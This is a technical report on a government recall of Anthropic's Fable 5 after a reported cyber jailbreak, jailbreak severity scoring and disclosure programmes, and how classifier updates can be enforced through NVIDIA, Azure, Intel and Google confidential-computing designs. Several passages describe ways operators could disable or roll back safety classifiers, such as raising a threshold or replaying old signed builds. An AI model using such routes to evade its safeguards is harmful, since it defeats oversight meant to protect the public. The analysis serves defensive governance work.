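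CNAS wrote in late June that the government needed a standing process for such incidents. It recommended a central place to report new jailbreaks, a way to assess their severity, and responses proportionate to that severity. It also recommended that CAISI and the National Security Agency meet with AI developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

### What the new classifier blocked

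Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. Prohibited uses include writing ransomware and sabotaging power or water systems. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are part of many security professionals' work but would also help an attacker. Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Benign uses include debugging and repairing known flaws. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the first two groups and allow benign uses. They let through many low-risk requests but block a large fraction of them.

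Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A user who gets slightly past the classifier will then usually reach only other harmless material. The margin for Fable 5 was larger than for any earlier launch. Anthropic said Amazon's technique had got into this margin and exposed only routine defensive work.

The company nevertheless trained a new classifier to stop the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

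The improved classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figures for this increase, though it had for its 2025 repair. It also did not say how well the new classifier handles variations on Amazon's technique.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic hasn't said when the new classifier was ready, but training takes little time, so most of the 18 days were probably spent on investigation, testing and negotiation.

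Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. It would give officials early access to major new models and their safeguards, share information about significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. Under the jailbreak commitment, Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify the government and give it the resulting safeguards for independent testing. The commitment doesn't require Anthropic to wait for the test results before installing a fix. If officials came to expect it to wait, every urgent fix would need another approval step, even on Anthropic's own servers.

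### A severity scale without deadlines

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Their draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

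| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker well beyond existing tools and other available models |
| Breadth | One technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | A user needs little skill or effort to turn the technique into an attack |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can't lower this level, but they can raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon or the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another. A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0.

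Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before anyone else did, the jailbreak would have been severe. A jailbreak that leads a model to the same flaw today scores zero, because ordinary scanners detect it.

By these rules, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that other models could do everything in the report. Treating the finding as an emergency would then have gone against the scale's guidance. But Anthropic proposed the scale after the dispute, and its most important criterion matches the company's main argument against the order. An official who cared mostly about how easily someone had bypassed the safeguards might weigh the criteria differently.

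The draft sets no deadlines for fixes. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity, but it sets no time limit for that confirmation. It makes no such promise for less severe jailbreaks. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

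Outside researchers can report cyber jailbreaks through a new programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* praises the programme's terms. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, can publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and can warn other developers. But the programme pays nothing and excludes chemical, biological and other kinds of jailbreak.

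In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed its own scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities. CVSS doesn't set deadlines either, but organisations that use it can attach their own. A contract for a partner or sovereign site could also set deadlines by jailbreak severity, for instance giving the operator one day to approve a fix for a CJS-4 jailbreak and a month for a CJS-1. The two sides would also have to agree on who assigns the level, since the developer wants quick approval and the operator may want more time.

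### The return to partner clouds

Mythos 5 came back first, after the government approved it on 26 June for a set of US organisations. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and the company said it would restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible".

The technology company Classmethod confirmed on 1 July that Claude Fable 5 was available again on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several developers (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). But Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* described the rollout to all three partner clouds as still in progress.

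| Service | Return of Fable 5 | What the companies' announcements say about the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own services | 1 July | Anthropic trains and updates them |
| Amazon Bedrock | Working by 1 July | Harmful prompts go to Opus 4.8, but it is unclear who runs or updates the classifiers |
| Google Cloud | After Anthropic's own services; no exact date | Unclear who runs or updates them |
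| Microsoft Foundry | After Anthropic's own services; no exact date | Unclear who runs or updates them |

If Anthropic hosts the classifiers and the cloud sends each prompt to it, Anthropic can replace them without asking anyone. If the cloud company runs copies inside its own data centres, it has to install each new version or at least let Anthropic install it. The later return to partner clouds would be consistent with separate classifier installations on each cloud, but ordinary work to reopen the service could equally explain it.

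More is public about how Anthropic looks for misuse after a conversation. When AWS launched Fable 5 on Bedrock, it required customers to agree to share their data with Anthropic before using the model. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days and its staff may review them, which helps it find patterns that don't show up in a single exchange. AWS warned customers that this data leaves AWS's security boundary. The same retention rule applies on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

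Anthropic and AWS built Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for customers who can't let their data leave. It keeps conversations in the customer's own cloud and entered public beta on 24 November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection," Wells Fargo's head of information security told Help Net Security. Anthropic plans equivalent controls for customers who buy through Bedrock, Google or Microsoft. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards looks for misuse spread across many requests, so it doesn't determine who runs the classifiers that block individual requests as they arrive.

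In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic required its protections to hold in third-party environments but kept its documentation of how they did so internal. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and designated it a Covered Model. AWS (2026) says Covered Models have extra data retention, safety review and access policies "wherever they're offered". AWS also offers Fable 5.1 in GovCloud, its US cloud for government and regulated customers. Its description of Covered Models doesn't cover how quickly a partner must install a new classifier or who checks that it has.

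### The same recall at a site Anthropic does not run

Suppose Fable 5 had also been running in a government's own data centre, inside a TEE, with a verifier that accepted only one exact build. This hypothetical case helps separate the steps Anthropic could have taken alone from those that would have needed the operator's help.

| Step | On Anthropic's own service | At the government's site |
|---|---|---|
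| Stop the model | Anthropic disables access | The operator shuts it down, or a lease runs out |
| Look for past misuse | Anthropic searches 30 days of conversations | The operator shares its logs or searches them itself |
| Install the new classifier | Anthropic replaces the old one | The operator brings in the build, and whoever controls the verifier approves its measurement |
| Redirect blocked requests | Anthropic sends them to Opus 4.8 | The operator needs a second model and the hardware to run it |
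| Retire the old classifier | Anthropic stops running it | The verifier stops accepting it, and the operator restarts any machine still using it |
| Test the result | Anthropic and CAISI send test prompts | The operator gives testers access or runs the tests for them |

By controlling key release, Anthropic could stop the old build from restarting, but could not shut down a machine that already had the key. A small site without a second model also could not fall back to Opus 4.8, so each false positive would become a plain refusal, and the new classifier produced more false positives on ordinary programming tasks.

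Anthropic shut out its American customers because it couldn't tell who was a foreign national. A US agency that operated the model and had a list of cleared staff could have applied the order as written and kept the model running for its American employees. A foreign ministry would have lost the model entirely.

The recall therefore gives foreign governments a reason to be wary of remote control. That control let Anthropic withdraw a model within hours, and it would be just as useful if someone found a dangerous jailbreak. But in June, a US order required Anthropic to use it to cut off customers worldwide over a weakness the company considered minor. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also concerns how much influence a developer should keep over a model it has delivered.

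A government might accept rapid classifier updates but refuse to let a foreign company switch off its model. Exact matching makes it hard to grant one power without the other. A developer that can withdraw approval from an old classifier can also stop the model from restarting, unless the site has a newer build that the verifier accepts.

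## NVIDIA's design for running private models on a customer's hardware

A developer that keeps a model's weights encrypted can control which machines start the model, because each machine first needs a decryption key. The chipmaker NVIDIA has published two designs for using this control on a customer's own hardware. One runs on Kubernetes, open-source software that assigns programs to servers and restarts programs that fail. The other uses virtual machines without Kubernetes.

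According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the Kubernetes version, a customer that uses a model through the developer's service has to send its data out, while a model with openly available weights can run on the customer's premises but leaves the developer no way to protect the weights. In NVIDIA's designs, the weights arrive encrypted and become readable only inside a TEE at the customer's site, and the developer doesn't see the prompts or answers.

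This privacy makes it harder to keep a classifier up to date. A developer that can't search conversations for signs of a new jailbreak will usually learn of it elsewhere, and then has to get the fix into a site it can't see into.

According to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the open-source Kubernetes version reached general release in May 2026, and NVIDIA considers it ready for production use in regulated industries. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and SpaceXAI as companies using the underlying technology on customers' premises. The stated purpose is to protect the model's weights and the customer's data.

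### How the key reaches the model

The developer, which NVIDIA calls the model provider, first builds a workload image, a package containing the inference server, which runs the model and returns its answers. The provider signs the image, encrypts the model's weights and writes a policy stating which software may have the decryption key. Other parties then register reference values for the software, settings and hardware they expect.

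NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes what happens when a server starts:

1. Kubernetes chooses a suitable server, and a program called Kata Containers starts the workload inside a small virtual machine that the hardware protects and measures.
2. Software inside the virtual machine asks the Key Broker Service for the model's key.
3. The verifier supplies a fresh nonce, so nobody can reuse old evidence.
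4. An agent inside the virtual machine collects evidence about the processor, GPU, operating system, workload and runtime policy, which limits what the host can tell the virtual machine to do.
5. The Key Broker Service checks this evidence with the Attestation Service, which holds the reference values.
6. If everything matches, the Key Broker Service sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel.
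7. The workload decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts taking requests.

NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* says the system must fail closed, meaning it withholds the key if any part of the evidence doesn't match. An improved classifier therefore gets no key until somebody registers its measurement.

NVIDIA explains that in the virtual-machine version, the provider loads the keys and the release policy into a key management service on the customer's premises. A server there can get its key without contacting the developer, which is useful at a site with a poor connection or none. But the developer's later decisions have no effect until they reach that local service.

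### Who approves a build

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides control among several parties.

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights, the workload image, the approved measurements and the conditions for key release |
| Key-release authority | The reference values, the verifier's policy and the key service |
| Confidential-computing software provider | The operating system inside the virtual machine, the attestation software and the measuring tools |
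| Platform operator | The servers, firmware, network and scheduling |
| Customer, as owner of the data | Who may use the model, what data goes in and which logs to keep |

A new build may therefore need work from four of these parties. The provider decides whether the build's measurement is acceptable, the software provider and the operator help register the reference values, and the key-release authority enforces them. One organisation can fill more than one role. For a virtual-machine version built with the security company Fortanix, NVIDIA says the parties should agree on ownership for each deployment. The provider controls the key policy to protect the weights, while the customer controls the infrastructure and its availability.

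Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if anyone other than the model owner runs the key-release service, and only software rules protect it, that party could technically decrypt the weights. They add that anyone who can edit the access policy can in effect grant themselves access. An operator with that right could also re-approve an old classifier without asking the developer. If the developer runs the service instead, a government risks a remote shutoff, as in the Fable 5 recall.

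The operator controls the machines regardless of who holds the keys. NVIDIA notes that confidential computing does not stop the operator from deleting a workload, blocking the network or refusing to start anything.

NVIDIA doesn't expect the parties to read all of each other's source code. They can agree on signed files, measured builds and permitted network connections, though a high-security site may still require an audit or reproducible builds. Without a full code review, the operator could approve a classifier update much faster but would have to trust the provider more. The design doesn't protect against a malicious image from the provider.

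### Where a classifier would fit

Neither of NVIDIA's image descriptions includes a safety classifier. For Kubernetes, *Workload and Model Lifecycle* lists the inference server, startup code, certificate handling and health checks. For virtual machines, *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* gives a similar list that ends with "nothing else". Putting a classifier in the measured image therefore applies NVIDIA's design in a way these documents don't describe, and the provider would have to add the classifier to the permitted contents.

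NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* for virtual machines requires any component that can read unencrypted prompts or responses to be inside the attested boundary. A classifier has to read them, so it would have to run inside the boundary rather than on an ordinary server in front of the model.

The provider could avoid building a new image at every retraining by delivering the classifier's weights as a separate encrypted file, as NVIDIA allows for the main model's weights. The code in the image would then have to check the file's hash or version. Otherwise, an operator could supply last month's file, which is genuine and which the system can still decrypt. Azure's confidential containers address this problem by accepting signed components that meet a minimum version.

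Settings need protection too. Kubernetes can pass them to a program through environment variables or files called ConfigMaps, and NVIDIA warns that the host can manipulate both unless the parties deliver them as sealed secrets. Suppose the classifier reads its threshold from a ConfigMap and blocks any reply with a risk score above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator could raise the threshold to 1, and the filter would block nothing, even though the code and weights in the image were unchanged.

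### What the change-control table requires

NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* sets out what the parties must do after each type of change.

| Change | What it affects | What NVIDIA requires |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, host system, drivers or GPU software | The evidence, or whether NVIDIA supports the setup | Check support again and update reference values before releasing production keys |
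| Guest operating system, attestation software or inference server | The measurements | Record the new measurements, approve the policy change and keep values for a rollback |
| Workload image, model files or model key | File hashes, the key's identity or the release policy | Register the new files, update the key policy and retire old keys under the provider's control |
| Verifier or key service | How the system checks evidence and releases keys | Run tests that should pass and tests that should fail, then check the logs |
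| Emergency disablement | Key release | Record who ordered it, why, what it affected and who can approve recovery |

The table gives the provider control over retiring keys but does not list an approver for every other change. The division of control described above suggests that the provider approves the workload's measurements and the key-release authority puts them into effect. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* for virtual machines says that even when an operator changes a measured component in an emergency, production keys stay unavailable until the parties have reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement.

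A classifier inside the workload image could come under two rows of the table, because that image also contains the inference server. One row requires the parties to keep the values needed to roll back to the previous build, and the other requires them to retire old keys. Both requirements are sensible for ordinary software, but after a jailbreak, a value kept for rollback could let the weak classifier run again.

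Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the weights and a second key encrypts the first. The provider can replace the second key without encrypting the large model file again, but this doesn't help if somebody has already obtained the first key. If the only problem is an outdated classifier, the provider can keep both keys and remove the old build's measurement from the release policy.

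Emergency disablement is much less selective. NVIDIA says it stops key release for "approved or suspect workloads", so it could prevent both the faulty build and a repaired one from starting. This would be useful if the developer had no fix yet, as in the first days of the Fable 5 recall, but once a fix exists, it is better to withdraw approval from the old build alone.

### Builds 41 and 42

Servers take time to change from one build to another, and the verifier has to deal with both in the meantime. *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025), from an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, recommends adding the new build to the verifier's policy before the rollout begins and accepting both builds while servers change over. If the rollout succeeds, the verifier stops accepting the old build. If it fails, the verifier stops accepting the new build and the servers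 return to the old one.

The Consortium recommends this but does not strictly require it. It warns that if the verifier stops accepting the old build too early, existing servers will fail verification and the service may go down. It also notes that an organisation's rules may require every system to receive a fix for a serious flaw within a set time, but it does not set a maximum length for the overlap window.

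Suppose a site has 100 servers running build 41, whose classifier misses a newly discovered jailbreak. Build 42 blocks it.

| Stage | Builds the verifier accepts | Servers on 41 | Servers on 42 | Can a restart bring back build 41? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 41 | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| Build 42 approved | 41 and 42 | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| First batch updated | 41 and 42 | 90 | 10 | Yes, including on the 10 updated servers |
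| Rollout nearly finished | 41 and 42 | 3 | 97 | Yes, on any server |
| All servers updated | 41 and 42 | 0 | 100 | Yes, on any server |
| Approval of 41 withdrawn | 42 | 0 | 100 | No |
| Alternative: build 42 fails and the site rolls back | 41 | 100 | 0 | Yes, and build 42 can no longer start |

In the fifth row, every server has the fix and the operator may consider the job finished, but build 41 can still get a key. An old configuration file could start it by accident, for instance on a server returning from repair, or an operator that disliked the new filter could start it on purpose. If the site takes 5 days to install build 42 and then accepts build 41 for another 14 days in case of problems, a downgrade remains possible for 19 days after the rollout begins.

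Operators have good reason to want those 14 days, because a fault such as a slow memory leak may not appear until the new build has run for a while. The quickest repair is to go back to a build that worked for months. Withdrawing the old build's approval on the first day would leave the site with no approved build to return to if build 42 crashed.

NVIDIA's table doesn't specify whether the rollback values stay on the verifier's active list or go into an archive. For a classifier with a known jailbreak, the archive is safer because automatic restarts could not bring back build 41. The operator could still recover it if necessary, but someone would have to approve it again, and that decision would leave a record.

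The provider could also prepare a different fallback, build 43, which would combine the inference server from build 41 with the classifier from build 42. The parties would approve it before the rollout, and if the new inference server crashed, the site could switch to build 43 and keep the jailbreak fix. Testing two builds takes more work, and build 43 doesn't help if the new classifier refuses too many legitimate questions. In that case, the parties could return to build 41 for a few days if they decided the jailbreak was minor enough.

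### Why withdrawal does not stop a running server

If the key-release authority withdraws approval from build 41 while three servers are still running it, those servers keep answering requests because they got the key when they started and the decrypted weights are already in memory.

According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it adds no delay to individual requests. Confidential computing itself reduced throughput by 1 to 7.5 percent in NVIDIA's tests with a large Qwen model.

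The key withdrawal test in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* also concerns startup. The provider disables a key, and the tester checks that decryption fails "during boot or startup". A system could pass this test even if a server that started an hour earlier kept running. Emergency disablement has the same limit because it stops key release but doesn't shut down machines that already have a key.

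Waiting for ordinary restarts could take a long time. Suppose the operator withdraws approval from build 41 while all 100 servers are running it and does nothing else. If each server has a 2 percent chance of restarting on any given day, about 55 of them will still be running build 41 after 30 days. The last one will take more than eight months to restart, on average.

Logs can help find these servers. NVIDIA wants each key release to leave a record of the virtual machine, the image version, the measurement and the time. The developer or key-release authority can use this record to see which build each server started with. It doesn't show whether the server is still running, so somebody also has to check if and when it shut down.

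### Restarts, repeated checks and leases

The simplest remedy is to restart every server that has the old build. If each server needs 30 minutes to attest and load the model, restarting all 100 at once would take the service down for half an hour, or longer if build 42 didn't start. Restarting ten at a time would take five hours and keep 90 percent of the capacity available. If the first ten failed to get keys, the operator could stop and keep the other 90 running.

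Gradual restarts work well if the site has spare servers. NVIDIA recommends running several copies of a service to keep it available. A small sovereign site with only one server would have to interrupt service during the restart. In either case the operator carries out the restart, so this method does little against an operator that refuses the update.

Under repeated attestation, the verifier asks running servers for fresh evidence, perhaps once an hour, so it can detect that a server is still using build 41 without waiting for a restart. Detection alone does not stop the server. The operator's network gateway might stop sending it requests, which requires the operator's cooperation, or the program inside the TEE might shut itself down after a failed check.

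In the Fortanix version, operators monitor regular attestation signals called heartbeats. NVIDIA presents these as a way to watch the system's health, not to remove a running model's key. Fortanix also issues certificates to workloads that pass attestation. If those certificates expired quickly and a server had to pass attestation again to renew them, clients that check certificates would stop connecting to an outdated build. But somebody who wanted to use the old jailbreak could ignore the expired certificate.

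Repeated checks can also turn a mistake into a large outage. Suppose someone enters the wrong firmware value in the verifier. If servers attest only at startup, the mistake affects each one only when it restarts. With hourly checks and automatic shutdown, all 100 could stop within an hour. Allowing several failed checks before shutdown would give staff time to correct the mistake, but it would also let build 41 run longer.

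Leases would be an addition to the key-release flow NVIDIA describes. At fixed intervals, the program inside the TEE would have to renew its permission to run, and a build that the verifier no longer accepts would not get a renewal.

When the lease ends, the program must delete its key, stop answering, and clear the decrypted weights, which would otherwise stay in memory. The code for this must already be in build 41, since the developer can't add it to that build after finding a jailbreak. The hardware measures this code, so the operator can't remove it without changing the measurement. The program also needs a clock that the operator can't slow down or, failing that, another limit, such as a fixed number of answers per lease.

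A shorter lease removes an old build sooner but makes the site more dependent on its key service. The figures below assume that each server tries to renew halfway through its lease, that renewals are spread evenly over time, and that a server keeps running until its current lease ends.

| Lease length | Longest that build 41 can run after withdrawal | First server stops in a key-service outage | Last server stops |
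|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | After 30 minutes | After 1 hour |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
| 7 days | 7 days | After 3.5 days | After 7 days |

If the key service fails in the evening, 24-hour leases allow the repair to wait until morning, while one-hour leases would shut down the whole site overnight. The program could also stop at once if the key service explicitly rejects build 41, which cuts the longest delay with 24-hour leases to 12 hours. If it gets no reply, it can keep running until the lease ends. An operator could block the connection to avoid a rejection, but would gain only the time left on the lease.

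Leases need a more reliable key service than startup checks do, because an outage in NVIDIA's ordinary flow affects only servers that are starting up. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* says the general release does not cover high availability for Trustee, the open-source software that handles attestation and key release, and leaves that choice to the operator. An operator that uses short leases would need at least a second copy of the service and a tested way to switch to it.

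If a disconnected site runs its own key service, the service can keep renewing leases for build 41 after the developer has withdrawn approval, until someone carries in the new policy along with build 42. The key service's policy could have its own expiry date, as update metadata does in the car-update system Uptane. Build 41 would then stop even if news of the jailbreak never reached the site, but a late policy delivery would also stop every other build there.

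NVIDIA advises air-gapped operators to store a local copy of the data needed to check the GPU's evidence. This data expires, and NVIDIA's tests require attestation to fail if such data is missing or out of date. If an operator forgot to refresh the copy, a server running build 41 could keep working while a server restarting with build 42 failed to get its key.

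## Azure confidential containers: signed components with a minimum version

Under an exact-match policy, someone must approve the measurement of each new classifier before it can be used. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, a policy can instead name a publisher and a minimum security version number, which the publisher raises when it wants people to stop trusting older versions. The machine then accepts any component that the publisher has signed with that number or a higher one. A site could therefore install a better classifier without changing its measured policy.

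Microsoft built this for containers of any kind. A container is a program packaged with the files it needs. The classifier examples below are hypothetical.

### Measuring a policy as well as a program

*Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes the underlying design. Azure runs a group of containers inside a small virtual machine that serves as the TEE. Software on the host, outside the TEE, controls which containers start and with what settings. The launch measurement covers the virtual machine's operating system and its guest agent, the program that carries out the host's commands, but not the containers loaded later. An attacker who controls the host could start the expected containers, wait until they received a secret and then load a malicious one.

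Azure closes this gap with an execution policy, which lists every action the host may request from the agent. The cloud customer writes the policy, and the agent checks each request against it before mounting a disk, creating a container or running a command. At launch, the host puts a hash of the policy into the attestation report's host data field, which nobody can change afterwards. The agent hashes its own copy of the policy and checks that the two hashes match. Johnson, Volos and colleagues explain in *Confidential Container Groups* that a key service can then release a key only to machines whose attestation reports show the expected policy and virtual machine.

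The team tested the design on an AI workload with two containers. One ran NVIDIA's Triton inference server, and the other obtained the key and opened the encrypted model file. Running inside the TEE cut throughput by 26 percent, and the policy reduced it by about 1 percent more. A classifier could run as a third container in such a group.

The simplest policy identifies each container by the hashes of its layers, the sets of files that make up its image. If the image includes a classifier's weights, retraining the classifier changes those hashes and therefore the policy's own hash, and the new policy hash needs approval.

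### A rule for version 42 and later

A policy fragment is a separate signed document that adds permissions to an execution policy. A rule in the policy sets which fragments the agent may accept. The documentation of a Microsoft developer tool, pkg.go.dev's *securitypolicy* (2024), shows four fields in that rule.

| Field | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| `issuer` | The identity that must have signed the fragment |
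| `feed` | The product line, typically the name of the container image |
| `minimum_svn` | The lowest security version number the agent accepts |
| `includes` | The parts of the fragment that the policy takes in, such as its containers |

A rule that admits version 42 of a classifier and everything after it might look like this:

```
fragments := [{
  "issuer": "did:web:developer.example",
  "feed": "developer/safety-classifier",
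  "minimum_svn": 42,
  "includes": ["containers"]
}]
```

The developer signs a fragment for each version of the classifier. The fragment contains its own version number and the exact hashes of the layers in the classifier's container. The host passes the fragment to the agent, which checks the signature, feed and version number. If they satisfy the rule, the agent adds the classifier to the containers it may run, and it checks each layer against the listed hashes as the host loads it. Exact hashes still protect the classifier from tampering, but the developer can replace the fragment that contains them.

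A fragment can also fix a container's environment variables, which would stop an operator from raising the classifier's threshold until it blocked nothing. But the documentation's example includes a pattern that accepts any value for any variable whose name starts with a given prefix, and an operator could still change a threshold covered by such a pattern.

According to Microsoft's *az confcom*, the tool that generates Azure policies includes default fragments for Microsoft's own helper containers, which do jobs such as connecting file storage. Customers can set a minimum version for these fragments or leave them out. A customer that keeps the defaults is already trusting Microsoft to sign acceptable future versions of part of the system.

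### Raising the floor to 43

Suppose a jailbreak works against version 42 of the classifier, and the developer fixes it in version 43. The developer signs the new fragment and the operator installs it. The policy and its hash stay the same, so the key service has nothing new to approve. In the earlier illustration, 21 days of approval left a site exposed for 24 days in every 30. If all 21 days were spent approving measurements, this rule would cut the exposure to 3 days. It would not reduce the exposure if the operator spent those 21 days testing the classifier.

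However, version 42 is still acceptable. Microsoft's *package ctrdtaskapi* (2023) shows that containerd, the program that manages containers on the host, passes fragments in. An operator that controls the host can pass in the old fragment and withhold the new one. The old fragment has a genuine signature and meets the minimum version, so the agent accepts it.

To exclude version 42, someone has to change `minimum_svn` to 43. That number is part of the policy text, so changing it changes the policy's hash and the host data in the attestation report. The key service must approve the new hash. Because host data can't change after launch, each container group has to restart before the new minimum applies to it.

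| Stage | Policies the key service accepts | Classifier versions that can start |
|---|---|---|
| Version 42 is in service | Floor of 42 | 42 |
| The developer signs version 43 | Floor of 42 | 42 and 43 |
| Every server runs version 43 | Floor of 42 | 42 and 43 |
| Servers restart under a new policy | Floors of 42 and 43 | 42 and 43 |
| The key service drops the old policy | Floor of 43 | 43 |

Raising the minimum version therefore needs the same overlap window as replacing an exact measurement. As in NVIDIA's design, a server still running version 42 under the old policy keeps its key when the key service drops that policy.

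Whoever writes the policy decides when to raise the minimum version. On Azure that is normally the cloud customer, so in a partner deployment it could be the developer or the partner, depending on who set up the service. The developer can give its own fragments a higher version number, but this doesn't raise the minimum in someone else's policy. The host can't lower the minimum without changing the policy's hash.

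Several organisations can jointly decide which policies to trust. Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP* describes how to run the Confidential Consortium Framework, its software for jointly governed services, on AMD's TEE. The framework stores a list of trusted policy hashes, and its members can propose adding or removing hashes. To raise a classifier's minimum version, they would add the new policy's hash and later remove the old one. The framework is less strict about the underlying virtual machine and can accept any measurement endorsed by the same issuer.

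A minimum-version rule thus speeds up deploying a new classifier much more than removing an old one. If the developer fixes a jailbreak every 30 days, exact matching requires about twelve approvals a year. With a minimum-version rule, the author could raise the minimum every 90 days, which would require about four. But if each increase takes 21 days to come into force, an operator could still be running a 111-day-old classifier, without the last three fixes, just before the next increase takes effect.

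Fragments can contain rules for further fragments, so the measured policy could accept a signed release list from the developer that sets the classifier's minimum version. The developer could then raise the minimum to 43 by publishing a new list, which is quicker than editing the measured policy. But the host also delivers the release list, so a dishonest operator could supply last month's list with its lower minimum. Only a minimum set in the measured policy, or one the key service checks itself, is safe from this.

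Another drawback is that the attestation report no longer identifies the classifier. Host data is the same whether the site runs version 42, 43 or 57, so a customer who reads the report learns only the minimum version. The report has a second field, report data, which software inside the TEE can fill with any 512 bits. A site could use this field to report the hash of the loaded classifier. A fixed component covered by the policy should write the hash, since a faulty classifier might misreport its own version.

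### What a single number leaves out

A minimum version can exclude only older versions. If version 45 turns out to refuse most biology questions while version 44 works well, no minimum can exclude 45 and keep 44. The developer has to release version 46 and raise the minimum to 46, which also excludes 44. With an explicit list of approved builds, the developer could remove 45 alone.

According to the documentation for Microsoft's tool, publishers typically raise the version number only for security-relevant changes, so several releases may share one. This works for ordinary software, where a new button or a faster search doesn't make the previous release dangerous. With a classifier, a release meant only to reduce false positives might reopen an old jailbreak. If both releases have the same number, the policy has to accept both or reject both. A classifier developer would do better to raise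 the number with each change to the classifier's weights, threshold or policy text.

Product lines need separate feeds for a similar reason. A developer might offer a general classifier and another with a looser threshold for vetted biology laboratories. If both used one feed, an operator could run the laboratory version at a general site and still meet that site's minimum version.

The rule also depends heavily on the signing key. Someone who stole it could sign a harmless-looking fragment numbered 1,000 that contained no working classifier, and every site would accept it. Raising the minimum version wouldn't help. The policy's author would have to stop trusting that issuer or require a second signature from another party, as Uptane does for cars.

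### Other places to keep the floor

Azure's fragment rule puts the minimum inside the machine's measured policy. Other systems keep it with the verifier, which makes it easier to raise.

Intel Trust Authority is a service that checks attestation evidence from several kinds of TEE. Intel's *Policy builder tool* (2024) supports a keyword, `sgx_isvsvn_min`, that sets the lowest version number the verifier will accept from SGX, an Intel TEE that protects a single program. The evidence from an SGX program contains its version number, a product number and a hash of its signer's key, which correspond roughly to Azure's version number, feed and issuer. Because the version number comes from the evidence, the verifier's owner can change the minimum without changing the program or its measurement.

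Intel doesn't list this keyword for TDX, its TEE for whole virtual machines, which would suit a large model better. The version number it lists for TDX is for Intel's own protective module, not the customer's program, so a classifier on TDX would need another way to report its version.

Even on SGX, setting a minimum version doesn't let improved programs through if the policy also requires an exact program hash. Intel's sample policy and a sample key-release policy from Microsoft both set a minimum and require an exact hash, so they would reject an improved program with a higher version number. Microsoft's sample also uses "greater than" where Intel's keyword means "at least", so someone who copied the number 42 from Intel's policy to Microsoft's would exclude version 42 by mistake.

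The IETF's Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) is a format publishers use to give reference values to a verifier. An entry can specify an exact or minimum security version number, which the verifier compares with the number in the machine's evidence. The publisher raises the minimum by issuing a new manifest. A manifest can also have an expiry date, which at a disconnected site would have the same benefit and risk as an expiring key-service policy.

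Google's Confidential Space uses labels instead of a minimum version number. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* describes four labels for the base image, the operating system underneath the customer's container. LATEST applies to the newest image for about a month. STABLE applies for about six months, and Google recommends that policies require it. USABLE covers older images that Google no longer supports, and EXPERIMENTAL marks images meant only for testing. From 1 April 2027, Google will remove the STABLE label when an image's six months end, and it can remove the label early if someone discovers a critical vulnerability.

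A policy that requires STABLE therefore gets stricter without anyone editing it. This is convenient, but it also lets Google make a machine fail its next check. Google warns against requiring LATEST for long-running programs, because a new image could be released while a program is running and make it fail at its next attestation token refresh.

The labels cover only Google's base image. For the customer's own container, a policy can require either an exact hash or a signature from a named key. The signature option also accepts old versions signed with that key, as AWS's PCR8 does.

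| System | What the rule covers | Who moves the floor | Does moving it change the measured policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure policy fragment | A signed container | The author of the execution policy | Yes |
| Intel Trust Authority | A program in SGX | The owner of the verifier's policy | No |
| CoRIM | Any component whose evidence includes a version number | The publisher of the reference values | No |
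| Google Confidential Space | Google's base image | Google | No |

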